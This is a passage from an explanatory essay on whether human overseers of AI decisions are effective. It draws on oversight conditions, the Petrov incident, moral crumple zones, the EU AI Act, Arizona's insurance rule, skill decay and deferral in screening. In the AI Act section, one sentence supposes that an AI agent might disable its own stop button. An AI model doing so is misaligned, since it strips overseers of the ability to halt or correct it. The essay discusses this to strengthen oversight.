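A claims reviewer has causal power if her decision to pay a claim stands. If a supervisor routinely restores the AI's refusal, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish this from an option that is real but unattractive. If she has to write a long report each time she disagrees with the AI, she can still overrule it, but the extra work discourages her from doing so.

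The quota limits her epistemic access. Suppose she needs 14 minutes to read a patient's file properly and two minutes to skim it. To finish 120 cases, she can read only 20 properly and must skim the rest. If six of the refusals are wrong and she picks the 20 at random, she will find one of the six on average, even if she catches every mistake in the files she reads properly. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that selects the cases most in need of review, which would help her if it flagged the right ones.

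Even a sober professional can lack self-control, because it includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. By her hundredth case, the reviewer may have the same approval fatigue as people who supervise AI agents.

The insurer can also give her reasons not to act on what she finds. Let q be the probability, in her view, that a refusal is wrong. Signing a wrong refusal costs her A, perhaps in a bad conscience. Overriding a correct one costs her B, because an auditor will hold the lost money against her. Overriding is in her own interest only if

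q > B ÷ (A + B)

If a doctor is penalised four times as heavily for wrongly overriding a refusal as for wrongly signing one, overriding is in her own interest only when she is more than 80% sure the refusal is wrong. But if the two mistakes do equal harm to everyone else, she ought to override whenever she is more than 50% sure. A doctor who follows her own interest will therefore sign refusals that she thinks are 70% likely to be wrong, even though she has the power to override them.

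Making her explain her decisions could make her oversight better or worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who feel accountable may pay more attention, but that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. The insurer could remove this bias by asking her to report on a random sample of her decisions, whether or not she overrode the system.

Boring or pointless work can also weaken a person's intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to make sure borderline cases got fair marks. These were short workshops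 with small groups, so they provide little evidence of how people behave after a year in the job, when motivation probably matters more.

Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each condition is enough. They admit that their definition is vague, but argue that different jobs need different levels. The insurer therefore can't use it to calculate whether its reviewer is good enough. But the definition does explain why a single reform may achieve nothing. If the insurer abolished the quota but the supervisor kept restoring every refusal, the doctor would understand the refusals better but still be unable to prevent them.

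### Stanislav Petrov's decision

The most famous case of a person overruling a warning system happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the usual explanation is that sunlight on high clouds had registered as missile launches.

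In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have needed several more minutes to pick them up. He said he had still put the odds of a real attack at about even.

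Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to his commanders, who would have informed the country's leaders. He had no authority to launch missiles or to stop a launch. Nobody can know whether he prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often claim he did. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither side would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. His report still mattered because his commanders had only minutes and relied on his judgement.

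He was also an engineer by training, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the alarm on. The army reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook that night and gave him no reward. He believed that honouring him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system. An officer who heard about this would have learned that correctly overruling the computer would not help his career.

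Petrov's one success is very weak evidence of how reliable such officers are. Even if they recognised only one false alarm in twenty, there would be a 5% chance of seeing this success. To be 95% confident that they recognise at least nine in ten, the army would need to see them handle 29 false alarms in a row correctly. People also tell the story because it ended well. An officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well that night, but would have been useless in a real attack. The case shows that a person with the right knowledge can resist an alarming and confident machine, which is some evidence against the view that people always give in.

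### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues also use their first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility, and summarise the idea as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If the insurer's doctor can't change the outcome, she is useless as a backstop and isn't to blame for what happens. People in her position may also feel that they aren't to blame. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

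Other people may blame the doctor anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares someone in this position to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the instrument the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

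Certification rules can also put the blame on the pilot. Elish argues that under American rules an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't make sense of the situation, as on Air France 447, only the pilot counts as having failed. American news reports on the crash concentrated on the crew and gave less prominence to the speed probes, which Airbus knew could ice up and had begun to replace on other aircraft.

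Elish's account fits her third example less well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while that software was in control. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the driver had a working brake pedal, and the police said she had been streaming a television programme. Under Sterz and colleagues' account, she bears some responsibility, though others can be responsible for the same harm too. The stronger complaint is that she took so much of the blame that little was left for the people who had disabled the braking and then relied on one bored person to replace it.

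Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a dramatic accident, though she has too few cases to show how often they do. She doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, investigators had spent months on the case and had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

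Unfair blame also makes a backstop less effective. If the insurer's doctor knows she will take the blame for any payment she approves against the AI's advice, B goes up and she overrides the AI less often.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, faults the rules that require oversight. He studied 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

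His first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these rules require. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants despite advice to release them. None of the documents that call for meaningful human involvement defines it precisely.

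This leads to the second criticism, that agencies can adopt bad systems with a clear conscience if everybody wrongly assumes that oversight works. Green's best example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court worried about errors and bias in a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green argues that if the program never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries still apply.

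Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he admitted elsewhere that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives served as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system their superiors had chosen.

Green wants to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy. If people are to oversee it, the agency would also need evidence that they can, preferably from experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job. Until the agency produces that evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Similarly, Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires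 city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would monitor its officials' overrides.

This would have caught the claims reviewer's problem early, since a trial with a quota of 120 cases a day would have shown how few mistakes she finds. It would be harder to apply to rare disasters, because an agency could wait decades for enough real failures to prove that its staff can handle them. The agency would have to stage failures instead.

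### Replies from the defenders

Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting human oversight altogether because of its failures. They cite cases where people did catch a machine's mistakes. In one, staff at a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many wrong risk scores, as Green himself acknowledges. Their main reply is that nobody can judge whether oversight works without first specifying what it requires. When someone with no time and no authority fails to catch a mistake, that is evidence against that arrangement, but it may be only weak evidence against a better one.

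This is a fair point, but it could become an excuse. If defenders can blame every failure on a missing condition, no evidence will ever count against oversight. They need to say beforehand which arrangements they expect to work, which is roughly what Green wants agencies to do.

Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. They also divide the work into layers. One person corrects individual outputs, developers look for a gradual decline in performance, and compliance officers enforce the rules. This division makes it harder to blame an accident entirely on the person nearest to it. But when many people share responsibility, it can be hard to hold any of them to account, a difficulty that Elish also mentions in connection with the Therac-25.

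Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His evidence therefore counts against relying on a doctor to sign each refusal, but much less against having colleagues who audit the system every week or can process claims when it is down. He does not want to hand these decisions to machines either. He and the defenders still disagree about whether an institution may rely on human oversight before it has shown that the oversight works.

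### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the providers who develop them and the deployers who use them. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must build in suitable oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to take. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk.

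Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final text of the Act with their four conditions:

| Condition | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can override or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe stop. The deployer gives them the authority to do so. |
| Epistemic access | The person can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. The deployer makes sure they have the training. |
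| Self-control | The person can decide not to use the system, and stays aware of automation bias. |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly, though heavy fines encourage compliance. |

The gap in the last row matters to the claims reviewer because her employer could give her a working override button and a training course, then pay her a bonus for never pressing it. A court might decide that she lacked the necessary support or that nobody could oversee the system effectively under those conditions. But the Act doesn't define effective oversight, and Sterz and colleagues expect the courts to have to work out what it means. Asking her to stay aware of automation bias may not help much either, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training.

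According to the official commentary on the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override. Without such limits, an AI agent might be able to disable its own stop button, so people would only appear to have the option of stopping it.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Under *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little protection if the same blurred photograph misleads both people. The law can also waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate, although wrong matches can do great harm in their work.

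None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A hospital whose scan-reading software counts as a medical device therefore has almost two more years before the Act requires it to have someone who can overrule the software.

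### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

The AI Act may never protect the claims reviewer's patients, because its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance but doesn't mention a private insurer's decisions on individual claims. Arizona regulates these decisions through HB 2175, a law signed in 2025 that took effect in mid-2026. Under it, a health insurer can't refuse a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary until a medical director has reviewed the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI.

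Under this arrangement, a person reviews a claim only when the AI recommends refusing it. The AI can approve treatment by itself, so patients don't have to wait for a doctor to confirm an approval. If the AI recommends refusing one claim in ten, the director reads a tenth of the cases she would if she reviewed them all.

The Arizona rule gives the director clear causal power, since no refusal of this kind is valid without her. It does less to meet the other conditions, because it doesn't limit how many cases she reviews in a day or stop the insurer from rewarding her for refusals. The word "solely" also leaves the loophole that Green found in older laws, because a director who glances at the file before agreeing with the AI can say that she relied on both. A regulator would have trouble proving otherwise in any single case, but could ask the insurer how many refusals each director signs in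 a day. A director who signs 120 in an eight-hour day spends an average of at most four minutes on each patient.

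## How unused skill is lost, and how it can be kept

Arizona can require a medical director to use independent judgement, but her judgement may weaken after five years of agreeing with an AI. The fifth premise is that an organisation can keep people able to step in, at an acceptable cost. A hospital can fail to do this in several ways, which need different remedies.

A radiologist who read head scans unaided for ten years may lose the skill through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each decision to leave a task to the AI may be reasonable, but together these decisions wear the skill away. It considers this kind of loss the easiest to see, because earlier assessments showed the person was competent. It is also the easiest to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced.

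Her younger colleague, who has worked with AI since his first day of training, may never have learned the skill. If he didn't, a refresher course won't help him, and a new test won't show a decline because he has no earlier score to compare it with.

An older colleague may read scans as well as ever but no longer trust herself to contradict the AI. Suppose a finding that once made her 85% sure the AI was wrong now makes her only 70% sure. If, like the claims reviewer, she has reason to override the AI only when she is more than 80% sure, she will no longer do so.

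### Which skills fade fastest

People lose unused skills even when no machine is involved. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how trained skills decline without practice. After more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

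People retained their skill better on physical tasks and tasks that reward speed than on mental tasks and tasks that reward accuracy. This is a concern for radiologists, whose work is mental and has to be accurate. The size of the loss is less certain. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer analysis of 457 reports, points out that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps. Someone who has just finished a course may also forget faster than a specialist with twenty years' experience.

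Pilots show the same split between physical and mental skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were now much worse at recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations.

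Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the work. To see how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched various systems off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, switched off. As a group, the pilots still flew fairly well that way. During the arrival they strayed off course once in 48 assignments and missed an assigned speed seven times, compared with four times on autopilot.

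Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons instead of the computer that normally tracks the route. Nearly all could still tune the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four didn't set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

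Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, blocked sensors made all the speed readings wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

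Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't prove that they had lost any skill, but the results match the 1971 pattern. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Following along with the computer may therefore help to preserve the skill, though weaker pilots may simply concentrate less. Either way, an airline that tested only whether its pilots could hold an aircraft steady would miss their most serious weakness.

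### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

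Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

But the study wasn't randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a general trend, the season or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, doctors would have found fewer in the remaining patients without getting worse. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

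A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
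|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first period and the last. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. One weakness of the trial is that three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. Another is that it ran for more than three years, so improvement with experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held steady. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

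The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also mention a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI. People could pick up and drop a habit like that quickly.

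Even a temporary loss of skill would be a problem for a backstop. If a server crashes, the radiologist who takes over was using the AI the day before, so her position is closer to that of the Polish doctors. The Norwegian result also offers limited reassurance about experienced doctors. The AI made no measurable difference to their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

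### Learning with the answer at hand

For people still learning, a more relevant test is what they can do after learning with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had access to a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored about 50%, compared with about 65% for those who had not. The AI users finished around two minutes sooner on average, but this could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that someone checking an AI's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

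The way people used the chatbot seemed to matter. The four programmers who had it write everything scored 39% on average. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65% and took less than three minutes longer. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also cautions that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. The result does run against the commercial interest of the company, which sells coding AI.

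Larger experiments have found smaller effects. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by copying from the AI. When they repeated the experiment with a fairer filter and 585 people, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. People who said they mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI.

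In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles and let some of them buy hints for part of the session. Once the hints were gone, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy hints most cheaply took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had any. A hospital that checked only accuracy would miss this slowdown, yet a radiologist who takes a fifth longer may be too late to help the patient. People who had used hints also did worse alone than their assisted results predicted, so a hospital can't judge unaided skill from assisted work.

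None of these experiments lasted much more than an hour, so they are little evidence of what happens over a career. In medicine, the evidence on learners is more encouraging. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI with doctors who had trained conventionally, and found that the AI-trained group later did better on their own. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it isn't conclusive. Still, a box around a polyp shows a trainee where to look and leaves the rest of the examination to her, whereas a chatbot that writes the whole program may leave a learner with nothing to do.

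### Losing the confidence to act

There is less evidence that people lose the confidence to act without AI. Liu and colleagues let participants skip problems without penalty, and treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the fairer second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

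*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about how they solve problems. The share who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. The study treats lower confidence in checking answers to simple problems as a sign of lost competence, but surveys of confidence can't show that, because some people may have been overconfident before and become more realistic. An employer would need to compare people's confidence with their results, since a radiologist who stays confident after losing her skill could do more harm than one who loses both.

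### Where the next experts come from

Even if today's specialists keep their skills, they will retire. Specialists usually learn by first doing the simpler work of their field and having somebody correct it. A KPMG partner writing in Business Today argues that companies often automate this work first. Credit analysts and claims specialists, for example, built their judgement on the kind of case that AI now handles. Companies would then remove the work that trains people while still needing experienced staff to oversee the AI.

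A shortage of this kind can stay hidden for years. In a hypothetical department, 30 radiologists can read scans unaided, and one retires each year. Six trainees are on a six-year course, with one finishing each year. If the department stops teaching unaided reading to new trainees, the number of radiologists with the skill stays at 30 for six years, then falls to 20 by year 16. If the department then restarts the training, six more retire before the first new trainee is ready, which leaves 14.

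It is less clear whether the entry route is shrinking, and the KPMG partner offers no figures. In their review of earlier research, Shen and Tamkin report that less experienced workers tend to gain the most from AI in call centres, consulting, legal work and writing. This could make juniors better value and give employers a reason to hire more of them. A fall in junior hiring could also have causes other than AI, such as a weak economy.

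To find out whether traineeships still lead to expertise, a hospital would have to test what its trainees can do alone at the end of their course. Counting jobs wouldn't be enough, because the hospital might employ as many trainees as ever but have them spend their days confirming the AI's reports. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents for a task may never develop the basic skills they would need to become experts in it.

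### Practice that keeps a skill

The obvious remedy is to schedule some work without AI. Aviation has tried this for longer than most fields. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal operations, for example when the workload is low, and to emphasise manual flying in training.

Permission to practise may not be enough to keep a skill. Casner and colleagues surveyed 16 pilots. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two also turned off the flight director, and none practised navigating by radio beacon. The pilots therefore practised their weakest skills least. Casner and colleagues think that following the flight director by hand probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, a radiologist who reads a scan with the AI's marks on the screen isn't practising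 the search for a bleed.

Asking people not to use the AI may not work either. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. A hospital that wants its radiologists to practise unaided should switch the AI off for those scans.

Simulators let people practise for rare failures, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based ones can maintain mental flying skills. But pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the failure tests than those who hadn't, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A radiology department that runs the same exercise every spring may likewise leave its staff unprepared for other failures.

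Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate people who oversee AI agents, to protect their attention, and adopt routines that preserve their expertise. Rotation could serve both purposes if people alternated between assisted and unassisted work. The Polish study suggests that this may not be enough, because its doctors already did both. In their first three months with AI, they averaged about 34 unaided colonoscopies each, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the drop, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Norwegian results offer weak evidence that longer blocks without AI might work better, but neither study compared the two arrangements.

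There is no single figure for how often people need to practise. Casner and colleagues explain that American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying if they fly by sight and carry no passengers, but only six months if they fly on instruments, which demands more mental work. The 1971 pilots had already lost much of their mental skill after four months. But a 2011 study by Boet and others, which Casner and colleagues cite, found that doctors kept a complex practical procedure for at least a year after one simulator session. A hospital could find a suitable interval for its radiologists by testing them after gaps of different lengths.

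### Who pays for the practice

Practice on real patients can cause more misses than it prevents. In the earlier example, a hospital's AI misses two bleeds in a hundred, except in one bad week a year, when it misses forty and a radiologist who misses five takes over. If she keeps up her skill by reading one ordinary scan in twenty without AI, the hospital's average over the year rises from about 2.06 misses in a hundred to 2.20, which is still better than the 2.7 it would have without her. But the practice prevents more misses than it causes only if she would otherwise miss more than about 13 in a hundred during the bad week.

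This loss of skill affects the patients whose scans she reads alone, probably without their knowing it. The hospital can prevent most of it by having her read the scan and record her answer before she sees the AI's result, and then showing her that result before the report goes out. She learns at once what she missed, and the patient benefits from both readings. The hospital has to pay for the extra minutes. An airline can't correct a pilot's landing afterwards, which is one reason it pays for simulators.

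Learning without AI also takes longer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, everyone with AI finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, but four of the 26 without it didn't. An employer who accepts that delay may train somebody who then leaves for a competitor. As long as the AI works, a company that skips practice also has lower costs than one that doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others do the training. A rule that applies to everyone, like the limits on pilots' inactivity, removes this advantage. Public money could do the same for skills that matter beyond one company, such as those needed to keep an emergency department open.

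### Skills that nobody needs to keep

People have long given up skills that machines took over, often rightly. Few accountants need to add long columns of figures by hand. Keeping every skill that AI displaces would waste much of the time AI saves, so an organisation has to choose which to keep. A useful test is whether anyone would need the skill if the AI were wrong or unavailable.

A hospital whose AI drafts appointment letters doesn't need to keep an expert in drafting them, because the letters can wait a day if the software fails and any literate employee can spot a wrong date. But it does need somebody who can read a head CT, because a patient with a bleed can't wait. Practice would be pointless for a car's automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for any driver to correct.

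The test can also show which part of a skill to keep. If the flight computer fails, somebody on board must know where the aircraft is and what comes next. Whether they need to work this out from radio beacons depends on what other equipment still works. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less to programmers than understanding code and finding its faults.

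But a skill that nobody needs for its own sake may still be how people learn one that they do need. The programmers who worked without AI got better at finding faults by making mistakes in their own code. If a company stopped teaching people to write code because AI writes it, the company might later have nobody who could check the AI's code. So before an organisation drops a kind of work, it should ask whether its experts learned to recognise errors by doing it.

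A skill passes the test if anyone would need it, but not everyone has to keep it. A large hospital might need two radiologists on each shift who can work unaided, and could concentrate the practice on a group big enough to cover holidays and illness. A small clinic that sees one brain haemorrhage a year could hardly keep anyone in practice. It would do better to pay a larger hospital to read its scans in an emergency, provided that hospital doesn't depend on the same AI.

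## Designing and testing the human role

A hospital that has kept its radiologists in practice still has to decide which scans they look at, whether they see the AI's answer first, and who gets called in when there are problems at night. It also needs a way to detect when the arrangement stops working. These choices determine whether the skill it pays for under the fifth premise is useful when the AI fails.

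### Choosing which cases a person sees

Having an expert review every case often wastes the expert's time, so many systems use deferral, a rule by which the AI passes selected cases to a person. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. A machine that couldn't identify a character could reject it and leave it for a person to read. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the machine should answer only when its answer has more than an 80% chance of being right.

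Chow's rule treats the person as a fixed cost, though people are better at some cases than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained two functions together. One answers, and the other uses examples of the expert's past decisions to choose who should answer. In its basic form, the system defers if

P(the expert is right about this case) ≥ P(the AI's best answer is right)

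A radiologist who is poor at reading infants' scans would then get fewer of them, even when the AI is unsure.

Deferral can make a harmful review useful. The table uses the improved AI from the earlier net-benefit example, which gets 20 of 10,000 reports wrong. As before, the radiologist corrects half of the errors she sees and overrides 0.2% of correct reports, each mistake costs $1,000, and each review costs $2.

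| Per 10,000 reports | She reviews all of them | She reviews 500 that the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she sees | 20 | 16 |
| Errors she corrects | 10 (+$10,000) | 8 (+$8,000) |
| Correct reports she spoils | about 20 (−$20,000) | about 1 (−$1,000) |
| Cost of reviewing | −$20,000 | −$1,000 |
| Net benefit | about −$30,000 | about +$6,000 |
| Wrong reports that go out | 30 | 13 |

The break-even point is still about a 0.8% chance that a report is wrong. The AI therefore has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk, which is difficult. Chow assumed that the machine had the exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research by Fumera and others showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are very inaccurate.

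Breast screening provides the best evidence from real clinics. In Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used software that labelled the least suspicious scans "normal". The software warned the radiologist about the most suspicious scans only after she had read them and found nothing. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests.

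The software labelled 154,891 scans in the AI group normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. To find these, they recalled 1,905 women, or 95 per cancer, compared with about seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, the AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% above the other group's, instead of 17.6%. The radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read.

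That calculation counts only the cancers that somebody found. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label, so they may have missed cancers that the software missed too. They also chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.

A Swedish trial avoids the problem of choice by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them spot cancers (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is strong evidence for using AI to direct human attention,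 but weaker evidence for removing people, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

An AI that is less accurate than a radiologist can still help if it defers to the radiologist on the scans it is less sure about. In a simulation on past scans, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* found that the AI alone caught fewer cancers than a radiologist and raised more false alarms. When it handled only the 63% of scans it was most confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together did better on both measures than the radiologist alone.

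### Errors that the AI doesn't flag

In the example, the AI flags 16 of its 20 errors. The other four are spread over 9,500 unflagged reports, and looking for them would not be worth the effort. A faulty update would be a bigger problem if it made the AI miss 40 of every 100 bleeds without lowering the confidence shown in its reports. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, about 4% of the unflagged reports would then be wrong. The radiologist would still receive her usual flagged reports, so she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

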